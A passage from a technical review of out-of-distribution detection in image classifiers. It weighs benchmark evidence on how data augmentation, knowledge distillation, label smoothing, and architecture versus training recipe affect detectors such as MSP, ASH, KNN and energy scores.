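| StyleAugment | −0.24 | +0.50 | −0.68 | −1.79 | +0.04 | −0.84 |

On ImageNet-1K, the five augmentations improve near-OOD detection in 13 of the 15 cases. All five also improve far-OOD detection with MSP, but with the two stronger detectors, ReAct and ASH, only AugMix doesn't make it worse.

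This looks like the pattern that the invariance arguments predict. ImageNet-200, however, shows nearly the opposite. There, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from scratch, normally for 100 epochs and three times per method:

| Augmentation | MSP near | MSP far | ASH near | ASH far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.34 | 90.13 | 82.38 | 93.90 |
| AugMix | +0.15 | +0.55 | +0.49 | +0.76 |
| RandAugment | −0.17 | +0.21 | −0.82 | +0.63 |
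| PixMix | −1.19 | +0.10 | −1.02 | +1.11 |
| DeepAugment | −1.95 | −1.34 | −1.77 | −0.06 |
| StyleAugment | −2.35 | −1.69 | −1.73 | −0.20 |

Near-OOD detection now gets worse in eight of ten cases, and PixMix with ASH gets worse at detecting near-OOD images but better at detecting far-OOD ones. The OOD test sets are the same as for ImageNet-1K, so they can't explain the reversal. Invariance may still matter, but it doesn't predict which images will become easier to detect.

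The far-OOD losses on ImageNet-1K may have more to do with the detectors than with the features. ReAct and ASH rely on the pattern of activations in the baseline ResNet-50, and an augmentation can disturb that pattern without removing information from the features. Far-OOD detection with MSP improved on the same networks, which fits this explanation better than the idea that the networks no longer respond to unfamiliar appearances.

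Weaker classifiers explain part of the ImageNet-200 result. StyleAugment lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 83.4% and DeepAugment lowered it to 85.0%, and these two also reduced detection performance with MSP the most. StyleAugment lowers accuracy on both datasets and AUROC in eight of the ten comparisons, although Xiong and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that RandAugment, StyleAugment and AugMix all improve both accuracy and detection.

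AugMix is the only one of the five to improve AUROC in all ten. Its gains on ImageNet-200 are small, but they are about 2.5 to 6 times the standard deviation between training runs of the plain network, so they are unlikely to all be due to chance.

### Combining augmentation with a better detector

Zhang and colleagues call the effects of augmentation and post-hoc detectors complementary. Their example is near-OOD detection on ImageNet-1K, where AugMix raises AUROC by 1.5 points with MSP but by 4.0 with ASH. AugMix with ASH reached 82.16%, the highest near-OOD AUROC in their ImageNet-1K comparison.

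If the two effects simply added up, AugMix with ASH would score lower than that. PixMix on far-OOD images shows a discrepancy in the other direction:

| | AugMix, near-OOD | PixMix, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network with MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Gain from the augmentation, with MSP | +1.47 | +0.40 |
| Gain from ASH, on the plain network | +2.15 | +10.51 |
| Sum | 79.64 | 96.14 |
| Measured with both | 82.16 | 92.17 |

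Combining AugMix with ASH improves detection by 2.5 points more than the sum of their separate gains, while combining PixMix with ASH gives 4.0 points less than the sum. ASH is still far better than MSP on the PixMix network, but it detects far-OOD images better on the plain network. A user therefore can't expect to keep both gains by combining the augmentation that works best under MSP with the detector that works best on a plain network.

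### The same networks under 21 detectors

Krumpl and colleagues found much less benefit from augmentation, although they seem to have tested many of the same networks. The accuracies of the AugMix, DeepAugment and StyleAugment networks, and of the 90-epoch PixMix network, agree within 0.01 points between the two studies, so the weights are probably identical. Krumpl and colleagues averaged over 21 detectors and eight test sets:

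| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, 180 epochs | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| AutoAugment, 270 epochs | 77.52 | 89.54 | 40.22 |
| Baseline | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| RandAugment, 270 epochs | 77.65 | 88.78 | 43.16 |
| Fast AutoAugment, 270 epochs | 77.69 | 88.77 | 42.82 |
| Stylised and natural images | 76.74 | 88.62 | 44.79 |
| StyleAugment | 74.68 | 88.35 | 43.92 |
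| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.07 | 44.60 |
| DeepAugment | 76.76 | 88.03 | 45.72 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18 | 87.29 | 46.45 |
| Stylised images only | 60.22 | 84.65 | 47.16 |
| Diffusion-like noise | 67.26 | 84.24 | 53.83 |

Fast AutoAugment is a version of the AutoAugment search that needs less compute. AugMix and AutoAugment beat the baseline by about as much as scores could differ between training runs of the same recipe. Most of the others score below the baseline by about a point or less.

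Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the test sets and detectors. The 90-epoch PixMix network, for example, improved near-OOD detection with all three of Zhang and colleagues' detectors, yet it loses a point in this average. Only two of the eight test sets here are near-OOD, and the average includes many detectors that the earlier comparison left out. For someone who expects near-OOD images and plans to use ASH, Zhang and colleagues' figures are more relevant than this average.

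These networks also don't show the underconfidence that comes with mixup, although AugMix and PixMix blend images too. Expected calibration error is 1.9% for AugMix, 2.7% for AutoAugment and 1.5% for the 90-epoch PixMix network, compared with 3.6% for the baseline.

The two networks at the bottom of the table are much less accurate than the others. Given the usual ten-point gap in AUROC between correctly classified and misclassified images, each point of lost accuracy should lower AUROC by about 0.1 points. By that estimate, extra mistakes account for 1.6 of the 4.4 points lost with stylised images and 0.9 of the 4.8 lost with diffusion-like noise. The remaining loss must come from changes in the scores themselves.

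Ordinary photographs are already unusual for the network trained only on stylised images. Adding them to the training set raises mean AUROC from 84.65% to 88.62%, close to the baseline. RegMixup likewise removed most of mixup's harm by adding clean images back into training. Detection seems to suffer when either augmentation replaces the ordinary images instead of adding to them.

### Altered images of familiar classes

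Invariance should help most when the ID images themselves look unusual. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding three sets of images to the ID data: ImageNet-C, with corruptions such as noise and blur; ImageNet-R, with drawings and other renditions; and ImageNet-V2, a fresh sample of photographs. In this task, which they call full-spectrum detection, a good detector should accept all of these images and still reject new classes.

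The following AUROC figures are for ImageNet-1K. SHE is a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class:

| Augmentation | MSP near | MSP far | SHE near | SHE far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.79 | 72.32 | 61.21 | 83.04 |
| AugMix | 63.14 | 74.62 | 69.66 | 83.06 |
| DeepAugment | 63.51 | 75.40 | 68.27 | 78.85 |
| StyleAugment | 62.09 | 74.37 | 66.64 | 82.64 |
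| PixMix | 62.51 | 73.47 | 65.02 | 77.03 |
| RandAugment | 61.36 | 72.07 | 64.41 | 76.68 |

All five augmentations improve near-OOD detection with both detectors. AugMix with SHE gains 8.5 points, the most of any label-preserving augmentation in the benchmark's published comparison. On far-OOD images, the results again depend on the detector and are much worse with GradNorm, whose AUROC falls from 83.5% without augmentation to 76.1% with RandAugment and 70.0% with PixMix.

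Despite the near-OOD gains, training for invariance has made the scores only slightly less sensitive to appearance. With MSP, adding the altered images lowers near-OOD AUROC by 15.2 points for the plain network, 14.4 for the AugMix network and 13.2 for the DeepAugment network. The AugMix and DeepAugment networks still score many altered images of familiar classes below images of new classes.

### When accuracy counts as detection

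A different measure of success can change which training strategy looks best. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that a detector should accept an image only if the classifier gets it right. Their detection error rate counts two kinds of failure:

```
error rate = (correct predictions rejected + wrong predictions accepted) / all images
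```

Every prediction for an OOD image counts as wrong. The threshold is the score that 99% of correctly classified training images exceed. Four of the eight test sets contain new classes, and the other four contain familiar classes, partly in altered form.

One study compared ResNet-50s trained with AugMix, AutoAugment, added noise, stylised images, a mixture of stylised and natural images, and a form of knowledge distillation. The best training method depended on the detector. MSP and KNN did best on the distilled network. GradNorm beat ViM on the network trained with added noise but lost to it on the AutoAugment network.

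This supports the finding of Krumpl and colleagues that recipe and detector interact, but it is weaker evidence about which augmentation best separates ID from OOD images, because higher classification accuracy directly lowers the error rate. If two networks classify 76 and 78 of 100 ID images correctly and the detector accepts every image, their error rates are 24% and 22%, and the difference comes entirely from accuracy. The distilled network's accuracy was above 80%, which gave it an advantage before any detector was applied.

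Excluding misclassified images can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Zhu and colleagues compared MSP with GradNorm on an ordinary ResNet-50. MSP's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points better when only the correctly classified ones did.

The results also depend on the fixed threshold, so the strategy with the lowest error rate may not have the highest AUROC. At the 99% threshold, KNN on the ordinary ResNet-50 failed almost completely, accepting 99.5% of the iNaturalist images. Yet Zhang and colleagues report an average far-OOD AUROC of 90.2% for KNN on the standard torchvision ResNet-50. KNN can therefore rank most images correctly even when a few low-scoring training images pull the threshold down.

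### Cutout and random erasing

Cutout and random erasing both blank out part of an image. Cutout seriously harmed detection in Yun and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, but random erasing had very little effect in Xiong and colleagues' ImageNet-200 experiment.

Most of the conflict comes from the use of different test images. Cutout's large losses were on pure noise, which Xiong and colleagues did not test. On photographs, Cutout lost 2 points and random erasing lost less than 1. That difference is small for experiments that used different datasets, networks and detectors.

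The share of training images that are erased may explain some of the remaining difference between random erasing and Cutout. Random erasing typically affects one image in ten, whereas Cutout usually blanks part of every image. None of these experiments varied this share, so its effect on detection is unknown.

### Augmentation or longer training?

In Krumpl and colleagues' collection, the models trained with the two augmentations that beat the baseline also trained for longer than the 90 epochs of the standard torchvision recipe. AugMix's consistency loss adds more computation, because the network must process three versions of each image at every step.

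Long training alone doesn't seem to produce the gain. RandAugment and Fast AutoAugment also ran for 270 epochs and ended slightly below the baseline. PixMix did slightly worse after 180 epochs than after 90. In Xiong and colleagues' ImageNet-200 experiment, doubling the training time of the plain recipe made no difference.

Their recent experiment also tested augmentation at a fixed training length. Random erasing didn't improve detection, and TrivialAugment improved it only on CIFAR-10. This may be because CIFAR-10 is small, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

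AugMix's gain also looks smaller when training length is fixed. With ASH, AugMix improves near-OOD detection by 4.0 points for the 180-epoch network on ImageNet-1K and by 0.5 points on ImageNet-200, where training normally lasted 100 epochs. Longer training may account for part of the difference, but the two experiments also used different networks and numbers of classes.

Comparing networks after equal training may understate the benefit of augmentation, because strongly altered images are harder to learn and a network may need more epochs before the augmentation helps. Separating the effect of AugMix from that of training length would require training ImageNet-1K networks with and without AugMix, each on a short and a long schedule, with several seeds per combination. The published comparisons lack a network trained on the long schedule without AugMix, so they can't show how much of AugMix's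 advantage comes from the augmentation itself.

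## Does knowledge distillation improve detection, and why might it?

With MSP as the detector, students trained by knowledge distillation usually detect out-of-distribution images better than the same networks trained without a teacher. With other detectors, distillation can help or hurt detection. The evidence comes mainly from two surveys of published networks, and neither establishes why a teacher helps.

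### A difficulty scale for each network

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 ImageNet classifiers from torchvision and timm, using each network's own scores to identify the classes that are hard for it to detect. ImageNet-O, an older test set for hard cases, consists of images that a ResNet-50 with MSP fails to detect, and every other network in the survey did better on it than ResNet-50. Comparing a plain ResNet-50 with a distilled one on those images would therefore favour the distilled one.

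Their OOD images come from ImageNet-21k. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes themselves, along with broader and narrower categories ("bear" goes because "brown bear" is a training class). They also removed objects that usually appear together with a training class, such as pool tables with pool balls, and classes that occur twice under different numbers. Each remaining class contributes 200 images, 150 for estimating its difficulty and 50 for testing. The benchmark for one network then takes five steps:

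1. Average the network's MSP over the 150 estimation images of each OOD class. A high average marks a hard class, because the network is confident about images it should find unfamiliar.
2. Sort the classes from the lowest average to the highest.
3. Slide a window of 1,000 classes, as many as ImageNet-1K has, along the sorted list one class at a time.
4. Pick 11 of the resulting groups at equal steps along the list. Level 0 is the easiest group, level 5 the median and level 10 the hardest.
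5. At each level, compute the AUROC between ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and the test images of the group, also 50,000.

Using separate images for estimation and testing prevents a bias. If the same images were used for both, some classes would be placed in the hardest group only because a few of their images happened to score high, and the group would look harder than it is.

At level 10, detection is close to chance for all networks. The viceroy butterfly is a typical example. It closely resembles the monarch, a training class, and every network in the survey classified more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. The low levels correspond roughly to far-OOD and the high levels to near-OOD, but the levels are based on the network's confidence rather than on human judgement of similarity.

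### What the matched pairs show

To isolate the effect of distillation, Galil and colleagues compared only pairs of networks with the same architecture and training regime, except that one network in each pair was trained with a teacher. They tested adversarial training and ImageNet-21k pretraining the same way. Distillation gave the largest average gain at most levels above 3, while pretraining gave more at levels 0 to 3. Adversarial training made little difference.

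A plot shows these gains as mean relative improvements, but the text gives neither their size nor the number of pairs. The result therefore shows an improvement, but we can't compare its size with the variation between random seeds.

An earlier version of the study, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), covered 484 networks and kept 12,563 OOD classes, enough for 11,564 overlapping groups. In that version, distillation gave the largest gain at all levels, while pretraining improved detection up to level 6 and worsened it above that. Distillation therefore helped in both versions, despite their different networks and filtering, but it beat pretraining on easy classes only in the earlier one.

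The pairs are probably less varied than a survey of 525 networks suggests. A companion paper, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), examines 523 networks from the same two libraries. Its table of network families lists 55 distilled networks, 28 of which belong to XCiT, a single family of vision transformers. If the pairs have a similar make-up, the average gain largely reflects the effect of distillation on that family.

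The companion paper's distillation category includes ordinary students and pruned networks (networks with parts removed) whose teacher was the unpruned original. It also includes a method by Ridnik and colleagues that combines distillation with pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The pretraining data contains the classes that the benchmark treats as unfamiliar.

Galil and colleagues can defend including this method when the task is predicting a classifier's mistakes on familiar images, because pretraining without distillation slightly worsened performance on that task. The defence doesn't carry over to OOD detection, where pretraining alone helped. Ordinary distillation can raise a milder version of the problem if the teacher has seen more data than the student, because the teacher's predictions may pass on some of what it learned from that data.

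### Can networks with different test classes be compared?

Since each network faces its own test classes, a gain at one level doesn't mean that the student did better on the same images. In the following invented case there are only three OOD classes, and the figures are AUROC in per cent:

| | Plain network | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Viceroy butterfly | 55 | 60 |
| Ping-pong ball | 70 | 92 |
| Fern | 90 | 75 |
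| Hardest class | 55 | 60 |
| Middle class | 70 | 75 |
| Easiest class | 90 | 92 |
| Average | 71.7 | 75.7 |

The student scores higher at every difficulty level but 15 points lower on ferns. The averages are still comparable because both networks draw on the same pool of classes. If every class has the same number of images, a group's AUROC is the average of its classes' AUROCs. A student that scores higher at every level therefore almost certainly scores higher on the whole pool, and only the results at individual levels need careful interpretation.

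Galil and colleagues offer a different defence, which covers only the extreme levels. Suppose a student has an AUROC of 60% on the classes it finds hardest, and the plain network has 55% on the classes that are hardest for that network. Since 60% is the student's worst result on any group, the student must score at least 60% on the plain network's hardest classes, where the plain network scores 55%.

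That argument has a small gap. The benchmark selects the hardest group by average MSP, but AUROC depends on how the scores of OOD and familiar images rank against each other, so a class with a lower average can be harder to detect. If all familiar images score 0.40, an OOD class with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average of 0.50 and an AUROC of 50%. A class with two scores of 0.45 has a lower average, but its AUROC is zero.

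Some of the OOD images probably also show objects from the training classes, as many in SSB-hard do, because Galil and colleagues filtered whole classes, not single images. Such images can make accurate classifiers look worse at detection. Students are often more accurate than their counterparts trained without distillation, so these images would make distillation look less useful than it is.

The restriction to MSP is harder to overcome. Galil and colleagues also built benchmarks for MLS, ODIN and two other scores, but they compared distilled with plain networks only under MSP.

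### The same question under nine detectors

Zhu and colleagues compared five networks with their distilled versions: a ResNet-50, two sizes of ResMLP (an architecture without convolutions or attention) and two sizes of the vision transformer DeiT. MSP did better on the distilled versions, but the other eight detectors gave inconsistent results. KNN, for example, improved by 26.95% on ResNet-50 but got worse by 8.96% on DeiT-B, the larger of the two DeiTs.

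These percentages are evidently percentage-point differences in detection error rate at the 99% threshold, averaged over the eight test sets. Zhu and colleagues don't say so for these two figures, but they make their other comparisons by subtracting one error rate from another.

Distillation lowered KNN's error rate by 27 points, but the rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 was about 70%, so it must still have been about 43% on the distilled network. MSP had an error rate of only 31.6% on the ordinary network, so using MSP without distillation would have produced fewer errors than using KNN with it.

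Better accuracy can't explain the whole gain. A drop of 26.95 points in the average over eight test sets is 216 points in total, but KNN's error rates on the four sets with familiar classes add up to only 175. Even if the distilled network had made no errors on those sets, KNN would still have had to reject, on average, about 10 percentage points more of the images in each of the four sets with new classes. If each familiar set improved by a more realistic 5 points, that figure would be nearly 50.

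The distilled ResNet-50 thus gave KNN a much more useful threshold. Whether it also improved KNN's ranking by a comparable amount is uncertain.

The MSP result is weaker support for distillation than it first appears. MSP had no such failure to recover from, and any gain in accuracy would lower its error rate directly. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) distinguishes detecting new classes from detecting the classifier's failures. Galil and colleagues measure new-class detection, while Zhu and colleagues' error rate measures failure detection, so their agreement on MSP isn't a replication.

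The 8.96-point loss with DeiT could also come partly from a change to the architecture. Touvron and colleagues, who introduced DeiT in 2021, gave the distilled version an extra token, a vector that passes through the layers alongside those for the image patches, and a second output layer that learns from the teacher. The network's prediction combines both output layers, but KNN needs a single feature vector, and its result may depend on which token supplies it.

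### What a student takes from its teacher's outputs

The distillation loss itself gives a reason to expect steadier gains for MSP than for other scores. Its second term is lowest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. Two softmax outputs are equal exactly when the logits differ by the same constant for every class, so a perfectly matching student satisfies:

```
v_student,j(x) = v_teacher,j(x) + c(x)      for every class j

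MSP_student(x)    = MSP_teacher(x)
MLS_student(x)    = MLS_teacher(x) + c(x)
Energy_student(x) = Energy_teacher(x) + c(x)
```

The loss doesn't depend on the offset c(x), which can differ from image to image, so a student can match its teacher's probabilities exactly and still rank images differently by MLS or energy. The loss constrains KNN scores even less, because many combinations of features and last-layer weights produce the same logits. Of these four scores, distillation directly transfers only MSP, which fits the pattern in Zhu and colleagues' results.

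If this is the reason, GEN should benefit about as reliably as MSP, because it too uses only the probabilities. Neither survey tested it.

The temperature doesn't change this conclusion. If the teacher's logits are 10, 6 and 2, its softened targets at T = 4 spread probability much more evenly than smoothed labels do. But to match them at that temperature, the student's top logit must still exceed the other two by 4 and 8, so the student is as confident as the teacher once training ends and T returns to 1.

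In practice, a student only approximates its teacher. The loss usually includes the true labels as well as the teacher's outputs, and a student smaller than its teacher may be unable to match it. Most importantly, the student is trained to match the teacher only on the training images, so any similarity on OOD images has to come from generalisation.

### Why a soft target differs from a smoothed label

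Label smoothing and distillation both lower the target for the true class, but label smoothing lowers it equally for every image. Consider two photographs of wolves and a classifier with four classes. One photograph is clear, and the other shows a wolf that looks rather like a husky. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, the targets might be:

| Target | Wolf | Husky | Fox | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
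| Label smoothing, both photographs | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Teacher, clear photograph | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Teacher, husky-like wolf | 0.870 | 0.120 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The teacher's two wolf targets average 0.925, the same as the smoothed one. Now suppose the student currently gives "wolf" a probability of 0.95 on both photographs. The gradient on the wolf logit, probability minus target, is then:

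```
label smoothing, both photographs:   0.95 − 0.925 = +0.025    lowers the logit
teacher, clear photograph:           0.95 − 0.980 = −0.030    raises the logit
teacher, husky-like wolf:            0.95 − 0.870 = +0.080    lowers the logit
```

The average push is 0.025 in both cases. Label smoothing holds down the clear wolf as much as the doubtful one, whereas the teacher holds down the doubtful one more. This is an advantage for spotting the classifier's own mistakes, because the classifier is most likely to get doubtful images wrong.

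The benefit for OOD detection is less certain. An unfamiliar animal that shares traits with several classes resembles the husky-like wolf more than the clear one, so the student may have learned to be unsure about it. But the husky-like wolf is a familiar image, and lowering its score brings that score closer to those of OOD images. We can't tell from the targets alone which effect is larger.

Label smoothing and distillation may also shape the features differently. Label smoothing pushes all images of wolves towards the same features, whereas a student trained to match a teacher has to produce different logits for different wolves, so their features can't all be the same. Distillation should therefore slow neural collapse within a class, which could help or hurt KNN. Neither Galil and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues measured the features of distilled students, so we can't tell which from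 their results.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) showed in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing and distillation can also work against each other. A teacher trained with label smoothing produced worse students, even when smoothing had made the teacher itself more accurate. They traced this to the tight clusters that smoothing creates, which remove information from the logits about how much an image resembles other classes. In the wolf example, such a teacher would give nearly the same targets for both photographs. Their experiments concerned the student's accuracy, but if distillation improves detection through image-specific targets, a label-smoothed teacher should weaken that benefit too.

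### Testing the possible explanations

Galil and colleagues list the reason distillation helps as an open question. There are several possible explanations, but the published results give some reason to doubt each one.

Students often have **higher accuracy**, which by itself raises the AUROC of MSP slightly, by about one point for an accuracy gain as large as that from torchvision v1 to v2. Without the size of Galil and colleagues' gains, it is impossible to tell whether this accounts for a sizeable or a negligible part of them.

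The gains from distillation can't all come from soft targets teaching the student which classes resemble one another, which is the usual explanation, because some of the teachers pass on no similarities. In the standard DeiT method, the student learns only the teacher's top class, as if it were an ordinary label, yet MSP still did better on the distilled DeiTs. Such a teacher can still adapt the label to the training image. If random cropping has cut the wolf out of the picture and left a sledge, the original label is still "wolf", but the teacher may predict "sledge".

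The companion paper provides evidence, at least for familiar images, against the idea that a student does well simply because it copies a network that already ranks images well. Galil and colleagues measured how well MSP separates correct predictions from mistakes. Distillation almost always improved this separation, with the largest median gain of the methods they tested. Students improved at both this ranking and calibration, even when the teacher was much worse than they were.

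The pruned networks are an even clearer case, because each outperformed the unpruned original that served as its teacher, while networks pruned without distillation did not improve. Networks distilled from themselves tended to improve in ranking or calibration but not both, while a different teacher tended to improve both. So the choice of teacher matters, but the teacher need not estimate its own uncertainty well.

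*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) cites related evidence that a student that closely mimics its teacher doesn't necessarily generalise well. Students could still inherit their teachers' behaviour on OOD images, since the companion paper tested only familiar ones. Across networks, how well a network ranks its mistakes is only moderately correlated with how well it detects new classes, with a rank correlation of 0.43 in the OOD survey.

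Distilled networks are often trained for longer, which could itself improve detection. The matched pairs should rule this out, provided that "the same training regime" includes the number of epochs. The distilled ResNet-50 in Zhu and colleagues' survey is less well controlled, because the survey didn't compare it with a plain network trained for equally long. It appears to come from MEAL V2, which trains a network to match the averaged predictions of several larger ones. Still, doubling the training time of the plain recipe left AUROC unchanged in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, so extra epochs alone are unlikely to explain any improvement.

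Distillation may improve detection by offsetting harm from the rest of the training recipe. The companion paper lists label smoothing of 0.1, mixup with α = 0.8 and CutMix with α = 1 in the plain DeiT recipe, so plain DeiT's training already includes methods that harmed detection in other experiments. The DeiT teacher's label is a single unsmoothed class, even for a mixed image. Adding it to the loss could undo some of the underconfidence that smoothing and mixing cause. If so, distillation should help much less on a network trained with unsmoothed, unmixed labels.

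A result from the companion paper is at least compatible with this. Among XCiT networks trained without distillation, those with more parameters tended to be worse at ranking their own mistakes, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between parameter count and ranking performance. Among distilled ones, the correlation was +0.35. Distillation seems to have removed a problem that grew with network size, though the paper doesn't identify it.

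Of these explanations, image-specific targets fit the most evidence. They occur in both soft and hard distillation, and a teacher can provide them without being well calibrated, as long as it is less confident on ambiguous images than on clear ones. They also explain why distillation improves the separation of correct and wrong predictions. The explanation is weakest for OOD detection itself, because it assumes that the student's lower confidence on ambiguous images of familiar classes extends to new classes.

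An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same architecture for the same length of time on four kinds of target: plain labels, smoothed labels, the teacher's top class and the teacher's full probabilities. A fifth version could shuffle the teacher's probabilities among images of the same class, which would keep the class similarities but break the match between each image and its probabilities. The surveys can't separate the explanations because they used existing networks. Neither compares matched networks over several seeds and a broad set of detectors, so the effect of distillation on scores other than MSP remains poorly known.

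### Teachers chosen for their uncertainty

If the aim is detection, a teacher can be chosen or altered for that purpose. An obvious candidate is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately, because its members may disagree about unfamiliar images. Ordinary distillation trains the student on the average of their predictions, which discards the disagreement. Suppose an ensemble has two members and there are two classes:

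| | First member | Second member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Confident disagreement | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The first row describes an image that lies between two familiar classes. The second is more typical of an image that the members never learned to handle. The two averages are identical, so a student that matches them can't distinguish the cases. The entropy H of the predictions can:

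```
disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

both unsure:              0.69 − 0.69 = 0
confident disagreement:   0.69 − 0    = 0.69
```

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, kept this information by changing what the student predicts. Their student outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. Training makes the M members' actual predictions p_m as likely as possible under it:

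```
L = −(1/M) Σ_m log Dirichlet(p_m ; α(x))
```

Here α(x) is the vector of parameters that the student computes from the image. The distribution concentrates around 50/50 if all ensemble members predict 50/50, and spreads towards the extremes if their predictions conflict. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, this student detected OOD images better than either an ordinary network or a student trained on the average. An inherent difficulty is that ensemble members tend to agree on images they all trained on, so those images provide few examples of the disagreement that the student is meant to learn.

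*Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* uses "distillation" for something further from the standard method. Its student is a separate binary classifier that decides only whether an image is ID or OOD. Training starts with synthetic OOD samples and gradually makes them more ID-like, raising the confidence assigned to each sample as it changes. The original classifier guides this process, and the method doesn't need that classifier's training data. The method's success shows that a trained classifier contains usable information about what is unfamiliar, but it is weak evidence on whether an ordinary student would detect OOD images better than a plain network.

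*Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) tests calibrated targets more directly, using text. It calibrates a teacher's uncertainty before distilling it, with the aim of improving OOD detection over standard distillation. The teacher and a small four-layer student learned to classify requests in Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, and the OOD inputs came from collections with other subjects and categories. The gains were largest on two varied collections, CLINC150 and MASSIVE. This supports the idea that the quality of the teacher's uncertainty matters, which seems to conflict with the finding that poorly calibrated teachers can produce good students. The two findings could both hold if image-specific targets from any teacher help and those from a calibrated teacher help more, but this study did not test that on images.

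Mixup complicates distillation further when the teacher has to label the mixed images. If the teacher trained only on ordinary photographs, a blend of two photographs is an OOD input for it, and its labels may be unreliable. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* examines calibration, robustness and how much information passes from teacher to student in this case. It cites an earlier finding that giving the teacher mixed inputs degrades what the student learns. Combining mixup with distillation could therefore help less than distillation alone, especially at strong mixing, where most blends are unlike anything the teacher has seen.

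## Are comparisons between architectures really comparisons between recipes?

Most published vision transformers and newer convolutional networks are trained with mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, while the standard ResNet-50 is trained without any of them. Comparing these models with ResNet-50 therefore changes both the architecture and the training recipe. Where the evidence separates the two effects, the recipe matters far more for detectors that depend on the size of the logits, but the architecture matters more for at least one detector that doesn't. Pretraining on a larger dataset can matter more than either.

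### Two recipes on the same architectures

Torchvision has both v1 and v2 weights for several convolutional architectures, which makes a direct test possible. Xiong and colleagues measured five of them with MLS. The table compares ResNet-50 with RegNet, a family of convolutional networks whose proportions come from a systematic search. The figures are AUROC in per cent, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD:

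| | v1 | v2 | Change with recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0 | 72.8 | −10.2 |
| RegNet | 83.4 | 75.3 | −8.1 |
| Change with architecture | +0.3 | +2.4 | |

Switching the recipe lowers detection performance by 8 to 10 points, while switching the architecture changes it by at most 2.4. RegNet v1 and ResNet-50 v2 are almost equally accurate, at 80.4% and 80.9%. Someone who compared only those two would find RegNet 10.5 points better at detection and might well credit its architecture.

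The other three architectures are MobileNetV2, ResNeXt-50 and Wide ResNet-50. All five score between 80.3% and 83.9% under v1, and between 67.4% and 77.3% under v2. In an analysis of variance, the recipe accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the ten scores, the architecture for 8% and their interaction for 17%. The architecture's share is probably too low, because all five networks are convolutional and three are closely related.

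These shares also depend on the detector. Here are the same comparisons for five detectors, as changes in AUROC:

| Detector | v1 to v2, on ResNet-50 | v1 to v2, on RegNet | ResNet-50 to RegNet, under v1 | ResNet-50 to RegNet, under v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | −0.85 | −0.88 | +1.79 | +1.76 |
| MLS | −10.18 | −8.09 | +0.34 | +2.43 |
| ViM | −25.37 | −11.64 | +0.75 | +14.48 |
| Energy | −29.80 | −14.24 | +0.26 | +15.82 |
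| NNGuide | −20.91 | −44.27 | +0.41 | −22.95 |

With GEN, the architecture matters about twice as much as the recipe. The difference is even larger when MobileNetV2 is included, because its AUROC is 80.0% under v1 and 78.4% under v2, well below the other two networks under either recipe.

With ViM, energy and NNGuide, the recipe determines how much the architecture matters. The two networks are within a point of each other under v1 but 14 to 23 points apart under v2, where the better network depends on the detector. A ranking of architectures by energy score under v2 therefore mostly reflects how badly the recipe has damaged each network's logits.

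### Transformers with the modern recipe

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to one another through attention, while a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for the base size and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within local windows, and Swin-T is a small version of it.

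Torchvision has no weights for either transformer with a plain recipe. Xiong and colleagues could therefore test them only with a modern one:

| Detector | ResNet-50 v1 | ResNet-50 v2 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 79.8 |
| MLS | 83.0 | 72.8 | 80.2 | 75.9 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 52.9 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| ASH | 84.0 | 53.5 | 69.9 | 65.5 |
| NNGuide | 86.7 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
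| KNN | 80.6 | 79.9 | 80.5 | 82.5 |

Whether transformers do better than ResNet-50 depends on which version of ResNet-50 is used. With MLS, the ViT is 7.1 points worse than ResNet-50 v1 but 3.1 points better than v2. Both transformers beat v2 with all six detectors but lose to v1 with four of them. Benchmarks that use the standard ResNet-50 as their convolutional network compare transformers with v1, which is the less fair comparison.

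The comparison with the v2 ResNet isn't perfectly fair either. Transformers usually need a different optimiser and schedule from ResNets, so the "v2" recipe probably differs somewhat between them. But MSP beats MLS on the transformers as it does on the v2 ResNet, by 4.2 points on ResNet-50 v2, 1.3 on Swin-T and 3.9 on ViT-B/16, whereas MLS beats MSP by 2.4 points on ResNet-50 v1. This pattern would be expected if smoothing and mixing had damaged the transformers' logits too, but without a plainly trained transformer for comparison, that remains an inference.

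### One transformer, several recipes

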